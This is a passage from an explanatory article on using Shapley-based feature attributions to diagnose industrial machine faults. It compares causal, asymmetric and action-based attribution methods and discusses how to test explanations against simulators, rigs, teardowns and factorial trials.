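With load included, model B's causal values are (1.8, 2.2, 1). Model A is $2x_1+x_3$, and its causal values are (4, 0, 1) because bearing vibration adds 4 in both orders and casing vibration adds nothing.

Heskes and colleagues also divide each value into a direct effect, which comes from the model's use of the input, and an indirect effect, which comes from how setting that input shifts the others. Model B doesn't use bearing vibration, so the 1.8 for bearing vibration is entirely indirect. Marginal values include only direct effects, which is why bearing vibration got zero.

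The result depends heavily on the graph:

| Assumed link between the vibrations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing shakes the casing | (4, 0, 1) | (1.8, 2.2, 1) |
| The casing shakes the bearing | (2.2, 1.8, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| A hidden common cause shakes both | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Each shakes the other | (2.2, 1.8, 1) | (1.8, 2.2, 1) |

Records of the two readings can't show which row is right, because all four are compatible with a correlation of 0.9. The right row may also differ between faults, since a worn bearing shakes the casing but a loose casing mount could shake the bearing. An analyst who chooses a graph therefore assumes part of the diagnosis the mechanic wants to make.

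*shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python in which the user sorts the inputs into ordered groups, with causes before effects, instead of drawing every causal arrow. For causal values, the user also states whether a hidden common cause links the members of each group. If there is none, the method of Heskes and colleagues assumes that the members influence each other and treats setting one of them like observing it.

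That assumption can fail in a control loop. Suppose an insulin pump suspends delivery when glucose is falling. An analyst who put insulin and glucose in one such group would get values calculated as if cutting insulin lowered glucose.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge differently, keeping the conditional value function but averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. For the pump, this leaves the order "bearing, then casing". Model A's values are still (4, 0, 1), and model B's become (3.6, 0.4, 1). The contributions still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, but the symmetry axiom no longer holds. Frye and colleagues also allow the opposite rule, with effects before causes, for users who want to emphasise immediate causes. Model B's values would then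 be (0, 4, 1).

The order the user imposes can therefore determine the ranking. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values to study the prognosis of 845 people with colorectal cancer. It places genes before disease stage because genes may affect survival through the stage. In one of its simulations, genes were half as important as disease state under ordinary Shapley values and twice as important under asymmetric ones. The asymmetric ranking is reasonable if the assumed direction is right, but the change in rank isn't evidence for that direction.

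Heskes and colleagues point out that asymmetric values can change even when the assumed causal link has no strength. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two valves is open, and the valves open independently, each half the time. When the alarm sounds, each valve has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user declares that the first valve comes before the second, the values change to 0 and 1/2, although the first valve has no effect on the second. Symmetric causal values stay at 1/4 each.

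Heskes and colleagues also compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington. They chose two days at about 13 °C, one in October and one in December, for which the model predicted similar numbers of rentals. On both days, the marginal method attributed the prediction mainly to temperature, the asymmetric method mainly to season, and the causal method to both. The researchers prefer the causal explanation partly because it fits theories of how people assign causes, but they leave testing whether practitioners find it useful to future studies.

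### Why causal values still describe the score

All these methods divide the model's prediction, $f(x)$, among the inputs. Taufiq and colleagues say that Heskes and colleagues' approach estimates contributions to the true outcome, but its formula averages the model's output. The damping pad lowered the score by quietening the casing, which is consistent with Model B's causal value of 2.2 for casing vibration.

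To describe failures, the value function would have to use the outcome $Y$ instead of $f(X)$, where $Y$ is 1 if the pump fails and 0 if it doesn't. If failure depends only on wear, setting either vibration from outside has no effect on failure, so both would have an outcome-based value of zero. Replacing the bearing would have a large effect, but it isn't an input to either model.

The two calculations agree if the model's output matches the real failure rate whenever someone sets its inputs from outside. Accuracy on past records doesn't establish this, because in those records a quiet casing usually means a healthy bearing. With the pad fitted, the casing can be quiet even when the bearing is faulty.

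### Dividing the effect of real actions

The Causal Attribution Score (CAS), from a preprint of August 2026, starts with actions instead of model inputs. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, ask the user to declare a set of actions $Q$ and to give each one a baseline level and a target level. For any subset $S$ of the actions, $Y(a(S))$ is the potential outcome, meaning the outcome that would follow if someone took the actions in $S$ and left the rest at baseline. The value function is its average among cases with characteristics $x$:

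$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(a(S))\mid X=x\bigr]$$

The ordinary Shapley formula then divides the joint effect, $v_x(Q)-v_x(\varnothing)$, among the actions.

For example, a plant could declare two actions for pumps like the alerted one, with these invented results:

| Actions | Expected failures per 100 pumps |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Replace the bearing | 10 |
| Tighten the casing mounts | 18 |
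| Both | 4 |

Replacing the bearing and tightening the mounts together prevent 16 failures. Replacing the bearing prevents 10 if done first and 14 if done second, so its average contribution is 12. Tightening the mounts prevents 2 if done first and 6 if done second, so its average contribution is 4. The local CAS divides the size of each contribution by the sum of the sizes, which gives 0.75 for the bearing and 0.25 for the mounts. A signed version also shows whether each action raises or lowers the outcome.

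These shares are poor guides for choosing between the actions. A plant that only replaced the bearing would prevent 10 failures per 100 pumps, not 12. The shares would also stay at 0.75 and 0.25 if the whole effect were a hundred times smaller. Georgiades and Varnava say that anyone choosing an action must consider the raw signed effects. The table of expected failures is better still, because the plant can compare each row with its cost.

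The calculation is only as good as the estimates in that table. To get them from past records, Georgiades and Varnava need four assumptions:

- **Well-defined actions.** "Replace the bearing" must mean much the same job each time. If some mechanics also realign the shaft, the records mix two actions.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among pumps with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of action must be unrelated to how the pumps would otherwise have fared. If mechanics replace the bearings that sound worst and nobody records the sound, replacement will look less effective than it is.
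- **Overlap.** Similar pumps must have received each combination of actions.
- **Known interference.** The analyst must state whether an action on one pump affects others. The simplest assumption is that it doesn't, which fails if stopping one pump shifts its load to the next.

The main evidence for CAS is a simulation with three actions whose true effects the researchers knew. They ran it eight times with 2,200 cases each. The average error in the local shares was 0.107 for CAS and 0.173 when they estimated each action's effect separately. CAS identified the action with the largest contribution in 80% of cases, compared with 78% for the simpler method. CAS's advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact.

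The comparison favours CAS because the researchers measured error against the Shapley division that CAS is designed to estimate. The simulation also satisfied the four assumptions. It drew each action separately given a case's characteristics, and in most cases each action had a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the results don't show how CAS performs when overlap is poor.

Georgiades and Varnava also analysed two economic datasets, one on pension-plan eligibility and one on a bonus for unemployed people who found work. Each has only one treatment, so neither can test a division between actions. Instead, the researchers used SHAP to find which personal characteristics explained differences in the estimated effect. In the bonus data, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting how long unemployment lasted but 2nd for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. This supports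 their point that a good predictor of the outcome may be of little use for identifying who benefits from an action.

But the individual estimates were unstable. For one typical person in the bonus data, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration averaged −0.155 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.120. The researchers report no tests on machines.

### Settings that always move together

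Correlated inputs return in this approach as a lack of overlap. Suppose the operators of a plastic extruder always raise barrel temperature and screw speed together. The records show 10% rejects when both are low and 4% when both are high. Even if nothing else differs between the runs, the records say nothing about the two mixed combinations, and the Shapley formula needs both:

| Rejects with only temperature high | Rejects with only speed high | Contribution of temperature | Contribution of speed |
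|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | −6 | 0 |
| 10% | 4% | 0 | −6 |
| 14% | 2% | +3 | −9 |

All three rows fit the records perfectly. In the last row, raising the temperature alone would increase rejects. A machine-learning model trained on these records would still produce an estimate for each mixed combination, but only by extrapolating. Querying the model about an off-manifold input can show correctly how the model responds, but it cannot show how the extruder would behave.

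Even when the correlation between settings is slightly below 1, their separate effects are hard to estimate. If the effects are linear, their estimates have the same variance inflation as LIME's coefficients, so at a correlation of 0.9 the analyst needs about five times as many runs as with independent settings. The runs in which the settings differ may also be unrepresentative. If there are only 20 such runs in 1,000, the operators may have departed from routine because something was already wrong.

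Adjusting for confounders can reduce overlap. If operators choose the temperature according to the material, an analyst should compare runs with the same material, but those runs may all have the same temperature. In the extreme case, a controller follows a fixed rule and always takes the same action when the readings are identical, so the analyst has no alternative action to compare.

Before estimating effects, the analyst should count the records for each combination of actions among similar machines. If a combination is missing, the analyst can still estimate the joint effect of actions that occur together. For the extruder, the records might be enough to estimate the effect of raising temperature and speed together, but they can't be used to estimate the effect of raising either one alone. Estimating the separate effects requires new data, such as a factorial field trial that also raises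 each one alone.

### Later steps in a process

The effect of changing one step can also depend on what happens afterwards. In chip manufacturing, for example, a silicon wafer may go through more than a thousand steps before an inspection finds defects. In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) try to identify the steps responsible.

An earlier method predicted the final defect density after each step and attributed any change in the prediction to that step. Idé and Miyaguchi show that, in that method's model, predicting from an unfinished route is the same as setting the numbers that describe all later steps to zero. Zero has no physical meaning on these scales, so the attribution depends on an arbitrary reference.

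Their replacement compares the best results that the wafer could still achieve. If $F^*(z_k)$ is the lowest expected defect density achievable from the wafer's state after step $k$, the step's score is

$$\alpha_k=F^*(z_k)-F^*(z_{k-1})$$

Suppose the best achievable result before a step is 10 defects, and a long wait at that step raises it to 16, so the wait gets a score of 6. If a later cleaning step could still remove the extra defects, the best achievable result stays at 10 and the wait gets a score of zero. If the factory then skips the cleaning, the score of 6 goes to the step that the wafer went through instead. The final wafer has the same defects whether cleaning was impossible or skipped, but if it was skipped, the factory could fix the problem either by shortening the wait or by adding the cleaning step.

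Idé and Miyaguchi tested the method on 787 wafers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured values on a log scale, compared with 0.61 for the earlier method. But they used a neural network for the new method and a linear model for the earlier one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of considering later steps. In the two wafers they plotted, the largest jumps in the cumulative score coincided with unusually long waits at specific tools, which were already the suspected main cause. This agreement is encouraging, but they don't report testing whether shortening the waits reduced defects.

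Limited overlap is a problem here too, because 787 wafers cover only a tiny share of the possible routes through hundreds of steps. The "best" continuation may be one that no similar wafer ever followed. Idé and Miyaguchi note that designed experiments are often impractical while a factory is starting up a process, because there are so many adjustable settings. A smaller trial on the few highest-scoring steps may still be feasible.

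Repairs on simpler equipment can have similar downstream effects. If a technician lowers the load on a pump, a controller may open a valve to restore the flow, and the load may rise again. An estimate that holds the valve fixed would overstate the benefit.

### When to act on an attribution

Choosing what to inspect requires much less evidence than choosing a repair. A mechanic can reasonably inspect the pump because of a chart from model B, provided they also check the bearing. If the bearing is worn, the mechanic replaces it because of the damage, regardless of which sensor had the longest bar.

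An attribution can guide a repair or a change of settings directly only if the following conditions hold:

- **It concerns the real outcome of a named action.** If it concerns the score, engineers should use it to choose inspections and to check the model.
- **The causal assumptions are written down and defensible.** If engineers disagree about the direction of an arrow, the analyst should repeat the calculation with each version. If the recommended action changes, a physical test has to settle the question.
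- **The records include the reasons for past actions.** If they don't, the plant should start recording them and treat existing estimates as hypotheses.
- **Similar machines have received each combination of actions.** If they haven't, the analyst should report only the joint effect or arrange a trial.
- **The estimate allows for later steps and controllers.** If it doesn't, the plant should try the change on one machine or batch and follow it through to the final outcome.

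Engineers sometimes have to act before they can meet these conditions. They should then prefer a change that has a known physical mechanism and is easy to reverse. They should judge the result by a measurement the model doesn't use, such as the amount of metal particles in the oil, because the model's score can improve while the machine gets worse.

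## Testing explanations on real equipment

Opening the pump that triggered the alert would show whether its bearing is worn, but a plant needs many such checks to learn how often the explanations point to the right part. The table lists the available kinds of evidence, roughly in order of increasing cost and strength.

| Evidence | Standard of comparison | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' judgement | What an expert expects | Plausible but wrong explanations |
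| Simulator with known faults | The fault someone programmed | Faults and sensor problems outside the simulation |
| Faults introduced on a test rig | The part someone damaged | Natural wear and changing conditions |
| Teardown findings | The damage inside a machine from service | Faults in machines that nobody opened |
| Randomised or factorial trial | The change in outcome after an action | Slow effects, and other machines or conditions |

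### Engineers' judgement

In *Feature importances as a tool for root cause analysis in time-series events* (2023), Kuk, Bobek and colleagues studied a hot-rolling mill in Krakow, where rollers flatten steel slabs heated to about 1,200 °C. They had 14,443 records but no list of failures, so they used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and labelled the records it reproduced worst as anomalies. They then trained a classifier on these labels and explained it with SHAP. Temperature inputs became more important around three of the four anomalies they plotted, stress inputs around two, and torque inputs around one. An expert from the plant confirmed that temperature should matter, because it is the most important quantity in hot rolling.

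This is weak support, because the expert's reason applies to hot rolling in general and would fit almost any chart that included temperature. There was also no known fault against which to check the explanation.

People can approve an explanation without noticing a mistake in the data behind it. Zhao and colleagues considered their milling-machine explanation consistent with domain knowledge, although one of its inputs, the heat-dissipation column, revealed the outcome.

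An expert's judgement is more informative if the expert names the suspected part for each alert before seeing the chart. An analyst can also mix in charts from other alerts. If the expert accepts those just as often, the expert's approval has little value. Experts are probably more useful for raising objections than for approving charts, as with asthma in the pneumonia model.

### Simulators with known faults

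In a simulator, the researcher knows which fault is present because someone programmed it. A common choice is the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 20 programmed faults and about 50 variables.

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, trained an LSTM to recognise these faults and explained it with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In fault 11, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling system varies. For this fault, both methods gave the highest attributions to the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling-water valve. SHAP ranked the reactor temperature first, while Integrated Gradients ranked the valve first.

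Neither method could have identified the fault, because the simulated plant doesn't measure the temperature of the incoming water. The same three inputs were prominent for other faults that affect the reactor, including a sticking cooling-water valve. A technician would repair a sticking valve but should leave alone one that is responding correctly to warm water. The explanation can direct a technician to the reactor's cooling system without showing whether the valve is sticking or the incoming water is warm.

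The methods' explanations differed for fault 8, a random change in the composition of one feed. SHAP gave more weight to compressor work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water, while Integrated Gradients gave more weight to the reactor's cooling system. Gravanis and colleagues find SHAP more informative, partly because the inputs it weighted more heavily moved further from normal. That criterion is doubtful, because a controller can hold the affected quantity steady, so that the disturbance shows up in other readings.

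Dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used the same simulated plant. They selected the most important variables with SHAP, then ran five algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. They report striking agreement between the graphs and the SHAP results. But the algorithms received only the variables selected with SHAP, so some of that agreement was a result of the selection. Comparing the SHAP results with the simulator's own equations would be a better test, because the equations specify where each fault enters the process.

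A numerical test is possible when each fault has a definite location. Figueroa, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP Analysis for Diagnosing Anomalies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, simulated 2,000 lots of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips. Machine signals represented one production stage and images of defects represented another. The researchers added up the SHAP values for each data source and calculated its average share:

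| Stage with the anomaly | Share for signals | Share for images |
|---|---|---|
| Signal stage | 69% | 31% |
| Image stage | 26% | 74% |
| Both stages | 78% | 22% |

The larger share points to the right stage when only one stage has an anomaly. When both do, signals get a larger share than when the signal stage alone is at fault, so an engineer would probably correct the signal stage and leave the other. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The shares are averages over many lots, so they don't show how often the explanation of a single lot would be right. The researchers built the dataset so that different anomalies appear in different data sources, whereas on real equipment a fault at one stage often changes readings at the next.

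The choice of test cases can also make a diagnosis look better than it is. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model that classifies the causes of unusual readings in a simulated oilfield. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.82 on periods when a problem was visible in the readings. Including periods when a problem had begun but wasn't yet visible lowered the score to 0.72. A test that leaves out those early periods overstates how well the model performs when a warning would be most useful.

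*Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) reports 95% accuracy in locating faults, but counts two of them as one because they affect all the measurements in the hydraulic loop in the same way. The two can be told apart only at certain settings, and the plant can't always run at those. At other settings, no attribution method could separate them using the same sensors. Merging them is reasonable if one repair fixes both, but otherwise the mechanic still has to find out which fault is present.

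Real plants also lack a complete list of possible faults, and a mechanic who opens a pump may find something that nobody has seen before. By contrast, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tests language models on Tennessee Eastman data with a prompt that lists six candidates, normal operation and five faults, and states that the list is complete.

### Faults introduced on a test rig

A test rig has real machinery and sensors, and the researcher knows which faults are present. For the gearbox data in *Asymmetric Adaptation-based Real-time Fault Diagnosis Under Transitional Operating Conditions* (2026), a laser cut the faults to an accuracy of 0.01 mm. They included worn, cracked, broken and missing teeth, and two combinations of faults. Such precise damage makes an experiment repeatable, but natural wear is less regular and usually affects several parts at once.

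In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) set the spring tension of a real circuit breaker to 90% or 110% of normal and reduced the viscosity of its damper oil by 40% or 50%. Three accelerometers and a microphone recorded 340 opening operations. An autoencoder trained only on healthy recordings detected 98% of the faulty ones. The researchers then grouped similar recordings and used Integrated Gradients to find which times and frequencies distinguished each group.

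In an occlusion test, blanking the highest-ranked parts of the recordings changed the classifier's output more than blanking random parts, so the attributions reflected what the classifier used. But an engineer shown an attribution to high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds would still have to infer which component had been altered, such as a spring or a damper. The study didn't measure how often engineers could do this, although the rig would have made it possible.

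The attributions for a weak spring looked much like those for a weak spring combined with thin damper oil. Hsu and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign that the faults are similar, but a mechanic who relied on the attributions and fixed only the spring would leave the thin oil in place. The same problem arose with double faults in the simulated wafers, so any test of explanations should include combinations of faults.

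In rig tests, differences between recording days can also look like the effects of a fault. Hsu and colleagues recorded each condition in blocks of 30 operations, and two healthy blocks from different days formed visibly separate groups. They suggest that room temperature or gas pressure changed. The gap between healthy and faulty recordings was much larger, so day-to-day differences probably don't explain their main result. A new experiment could guard against such differences by alternating healthy and faulty conditions and restoring the normal settings at the end to check that the readings return to their original values. The study also covered only one breaker, which carried no current during the tests.

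Researchers sometimes compare attribution methods with each other instead of with the fault. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) compares methods on a gearbox rig using cosine similarity, which measures how alike two attributions are. Two methods that both highlight the wrong frequency can therefore get a high score. Methods can also disagree for reasons other than correlated inputs. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality* (2025) uses data from a designed experiment on injection moulding, where the experimenters choose the combinations of settings, and still finds that methods differ on the inputs' impacts.

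For bearings, physics can supply an independent check. When balls roll over a damaged spot on the outer ring, they produce impacts at a frequency that depends on the bearing's geometry and speed:

$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f_{\text{shaft}}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_{\text{shaft}}$ is the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ is the diameter of a ball, $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\alpha$ is the contact angle. With eight balls, 25 turns per second, $d/D=0.237$ and $\alpha=0$, the frequency is 76.3 Hz.

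*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) applies this kind of check to a bearing with an outer-ring fault. Its network predicted a fault frequency of 74.63 Hz, which is 1.69 Hz below the theoretical value of 76.32 Hz. This difference is well within the 5 Hz band in which the network's diagnoses were most reliable.

Such a match is much stronger evidence of a bearing fault than a long vibration bar, but a wide band can include vibration from other causes. A misaligned shaft can also cause vibration at multiples of its speed, and in the worked example three times the shaft speed is 75 Hz. An engineer should therefore look for further evidence, such as peaks at twice and three times the bearing's fault frequency.

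### The teardown agreement rate

Machines from normal service can be used to test explanations of natural faults. The teardown agreement rate is the share of opened or inspected machines in which the fault found matches the one the explanation indicated. Steurtewagen and colleagues similarly compared the inputs SHAP highlighted with fault reports on gas compressors, but published comparisons with teardown findings seem to be rare.

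Before the first teardown, the plant should decide what counts as a match between an explanation and the damage mechanics find. For example, an explanation might match if its highest-ranked group of inputs belongs to the part with the most serious damage. The rule must also cover machines with two faults and machines with none. If mechanics open 40 pumps and find matching faults in 30, different faults in 6 and no fault in 4, the match rate is 30/40, or 75%. Leaving out the 4 pumps without faults would raise it to 83%.

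Now suppose that a plant has opened 36 pumps in all and found 30 matches. The rate is 30/36, or 83%, but another 36 pumps could easily give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, allows for this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of teardowns, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=30/36$ and $n=36$, the result is 0.80 ± 0.12, or about 68% to 92%. Narrowing the interval to about ±5 percentage points would take more than 200 teardowns. The formula is valid only if the teardowns are independent. If the 36 came from only six pumps that kept developing the same fault, the uncertainty would be greater.

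The plant also needs a baseline. If 70% of the opened pumps have worn bearings, labeling every alert "check the bearing" would be right 70% of the time. That rate is within the interval from 68% to 92%, so these teardowns wouldn't clearly show that the explanations do better than the label. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of fault would help, because a method could find every worn bearing and miss every loose mount.

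### How acting on predictions distorts the evidence

Mechanics usually open only the machines that raised an alert. The agreement rate therefore leaves out faults the model missed. It can also be too high if mechanics are more willing to open a pump when its chart looks plausible.

The remedy is to inspect some machines at random, including ones without alerts. Suppose the 36 opened pumps all had faults, and another 600 pumps raised no alert. If mechanics inspect a random 60 of the 600 and find 3 faults, they can estimate that about 30 of the 600 are faulty. The fleet would then have about 66 faulty pumps. The explanations located the fault in 30 of the 36 opened pumps, or 45% of the estimated total. With only 60 random inspections, the number of missed faults could be from about 10 to 80, so the 45% is also uncertain. Where opening a machine is expensive or might damage it, an oil sample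 or a camera inspection can provide some of the same information.

**Repairs prevent the failures that would have tested the prediction.** Suppose 100 pumps trigger alerts for high bearing vibration, and 40 of them would fail within a month without repair. The plant repairs 90, chosen at random, and all the repairs work. About 4 of the other 10 then fail. An analyst who counted every pump that didn't fail as a false alarm would find about 96 false alarms. A model trained on these records could learn that high vibration is fairly safe, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was.

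Mechanics can reduce this problem by recording the condition of each part they remove. A badly worn bearing then counts as a fault even though it never failed in service. The record still doesn't show whether the bearing would have lasted another month. Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, the plant could find out by delaying some repairs at random and monitoring those machines closely.

**Inspectors who have seen the explanation look for the fault it suggests.** A mechanic who expects a worn bearing may find slight wear, record a match and never check the casing mounts. In a blind inspection, the mechanic knows that the pump needs checking but doesn't see the explanation. The mechanic follows the same checklist for every pump and records the findings before a colleague compares them with the explanation. If this takes too long every time, the plant can hide the explanation for a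 random half of the teardowns and compare how often the findings match it in each half. With only 18 teardowns in each half, the difference would be uncertain by roughly 24 percentage points in either direction.

A staged rollout helps measure whether a new system improves results. The plant starts using it on one group of machines at a time, in random order, and the groups still waiting serve as controls. To measure the effect of the explanations separately, the plant should give every group the alerts from the beginning and introduce the charts that explain them in stages.

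An explanation can help people do better work without identifying a cause. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a field experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The experiment tested how well they inspected products by eye, not whether the explanations showed what had caused a defect.

### A factorial trial in a semiconductor factory

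A factorial trial tests several actions in every combination. In the clearest industrial example, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (2022), Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel used SHAP to choose two changes at a Swiss semiconductor factory and then tested them.

The factory, owned by Hitachi ABB, made transistor chips in 200 processes. The researchers had records of 1,197 production batches with 3,614 measured parameters. The outcome was yield, the share of chips that passed the final test. To protect confidential figures, the company rescaled yield so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best scored 100. The average score was 82.1, with a standard deviation of 12.3.

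They trained a boosted-tree model on 957 batches and kept 240 for testing. Its average error on the test batches was 6.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the best linear model. For each parameter, they averaged the absolute SHAP values across the training batches. They then added up these averages for all the parameters in each process:

$$\Theta_k=\sum_{j\in P_k}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

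Here $\Theta_k$ is the importance of process $k$, $P_k$ is its set of parameters, $M$ is the number of batches, and $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the SHAP value of parameter $j$ for batch $i$. Positive and negative contributions don't cancel in the sum, so it differs from a Shapley value for the whole process.

Process 25, which implants impurities into the silicon, had the highest importance, 4.18. Process 166, an etching process, came second with 2.30. Of the 200 processes, 159 had an importance below 0.1.

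Engineers couldn't directly set the parameters in processes 25 and 166, but they suspected that the readings depended on which machine did the work. The researchers therefore added up each batch's signed SHAP values within each process and averaged the totals by machine. The averages ranged from −13.4 for the worst machine to +2.4 for the best in process 25, and from −13.5 to +1.6 in process 166. The researchers proposed sending wafers through the best machine in each process.

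Hitachi ABB tested the actions on 24 wafers from one new batch, with six wafers in each group. All the other processes were the same for every group. These were the normalised yields:

| | Worst machine in process 166 | Best machine in process 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst machine in process 25 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best machine in process 25 | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Changing both machines raised the yield by 47.8 points. Changing only process 25 raised it by 12.4 points, and changing only process 166 raised it by 47.5. Once process 166 used its best machine, changing process 25 added 0.3 points. Dividing the joint gain with the Shapley formula gives process 25 about 6 points and process 166 about 41, so the process with the larger attribution in the explanation had a much smaller effect on the yield.

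Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the worst machines in process 25 more often than those in process 166. This matters because the average attribution depends on how often a machine is used as well as how much it lowers yield. In a simple model where a share $p$ of batches goes through a machine that lowers yield by $\Delta$ points, the average absolute attribution is $2p(1-p)\Delta$. A machine that lowers yield by 10 points and handles 20% of batches has an average attribution of 3.2. One that lowers yield by 30 points but handles only 5% of batches has an average of 2.85, although avoiding it would help an affected batch three times as much.

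This explanation accounts for the order of the importance scores, but probably not for the whole difference between the trial results. The machine averages aren't weighted by how often the factory used each machine. The difference between the best and worst machine was about 16 points for process 25 and 15 for process 166, which suggests nearly equal effects. The model may have underestimated the damage done by rarely used machines, or the small trial may have given an unusual result.

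The combined effect of the two changes is also puzzling. Senoner and colleagues note that the two effects don't simply add up because nobody can restore a damaged chip. But if each bad machine ruined certain chips regardless of the other machine, fixing process 25 would save at least as many chips after process 166 was fixed as before. In the trial, fixing process 25 gained 12.4 points before process 166 was fixed and only 0.3 points after. Either the two kinds of damage interact in some other way or the difference is partly chance. Readers can't tell which is more likely because the paper reports group averages without the variation between wafers.

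Each group contained 372 chips but only six wafers, which is a small sample because chips on the same wafer share its damage. If all six wafers went through a machine in a single run, they also shared that run's problems. The company selected the batch at random, but the paper doesn't describe how the company assigned wafers to groups. The trial also compared the worst machines with the best, so most batches would gain much less than 47.8 points.

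The headline result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, comes from comparing the group that received both changes with the historical average, not with the trial's control group. On the normalised scale, yield rose from 82.1 to 86.0. About half of the historical batches already had yields above 85.5, so one batch at 86.0 is unremarkable. With a standard deviation of 12.3 points between batches, a randomised comparison would need about 160 batches on each route for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.9-point difference. The large differences within the trial batch are much better evidence that the machines mattered.

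Physical evidence supports the choice of machines. After the trial, the factory's experts attributed the problem in process 25 to particles from the two worse machines. In process 166, they identified a type of machine whose loading mechanism scratched the wafers. SHAP had helped to find the processes and machines, and the experts then worked out how those machines caused the problems.

A random forest selected the same two processes and the same machines, so the choice didn't depend on one type of model either. But a lasso model found only a parameter from process 25 and nothing from process 166, which had the larger effect in the trial. The paper also compares SHAP with a decision tree, which missed the harm done by the worst machine in process 166. For a plant that repeats this work, another useful comparison would be a table of average yields by machine, which needs no model.

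Hitachi ABB then applied the method to a different transistor chip and changed two etching processes. Yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020. The comparison had no control group, so other changes in the factory could have contributed. The company had also chosen the product because its yield was low, and unusually low figures often recover somewhat without any action. Randomly assigning some batches to the old etching processes during July and August would have addressed both problems.

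The trial is good evidence that attributions can narrow a search from 200 processes to two worth testing. It doesn't establish how often such a search succeeds, because the factory tested no processes with low or average importance for comparison. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 34% by the Wilson formula. The trial also doesn't support using the size of an attribution to predict the benefit of a change.

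No independent replication of the Hitachi ABB trial seems to have appeared. Later studies have improved the attribution methods for similar data. For example, *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025) proposes a Shapley method that avoids unrealistic process routes and demonstrates it on real data from the Albany NanoTech factory. Unlike the Hitachi ABB trial, this case study doesn't test whether changing the process improves the wafers.

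Trials can also reveal causes that no attribution from past records would find. Senoner and colleagues give the example of an oven that always runs at the wrong temperature. Every product is defective, but temperature never varies, so the model can't connect it with the defects. *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning* (2024), a study of LED production, points out that manufacturers usually hold recipe settings constant once a product is in full production. To learn what those settings do, someone has to change them deliberately and measure the result.

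## Deciding whether to act, and what the operator should see

A mechanic who receives the pump's alert has to decide whether to act and, if so, what to do. Whether to act depends on how likely the pump is to fail and how much a failure would cost. Feature attribution helps only with deciding what to do. A repair isn't worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of failure and waiting isn't safe at 30%, however convincing or confusing the chart is. The exception is when the chart helps someone find a false sensor reading, because correcting it can change the probability.

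### When a repair is worth its cost

Suppose a repair costs 40,000 euros and a failure costs 400,000. If the plant repairs the pump, it pays 40,000 whether or not the pump would have failed. If it waits, its expected cost is the probability of failure, $p$, times 400,000. With $C$ for the cost of the repair and $F$ for the cost of the failure, the repair is cheaper on average when

$$pF>C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{F}=\frac{40{,}000}{400{,}000}=10\%$$

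The rule assumes that the repair always prevents the failure and does no harm. If the repair works only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 12.5%. If instead mistakes during the work cause 2% of repaired pumps to fail, the threshold is 12%. The rule also assumes that the plant can't choose to repair the pump later. A plant that can decide again next week should compare repairing now with repairing next week, so only the chance of failure before then counts against waiting.

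Finally, the rule uses only average costs. If a failure could injure someone or bankrupt the company, the plant should first rule out every option that breaks its safety limits, then choose among the rest by expected cost.

The probability also has to be calibrated, which means that about 12% of the pumps given a 12% chance of failure do fail. The alerted pump's score of 5 isn't a probability, but an analyst could convert it to one by looking up past pumps with similar scores. If 24 of 200 such pumps failed within 30 days, the estimate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. The interval includes the 10% threshold, so either repairing or waiting could be the wrong choice. If the true figure is 8%, repairing loses about 8,000 on average, while if it is 17%, waiting loses about 28,000.

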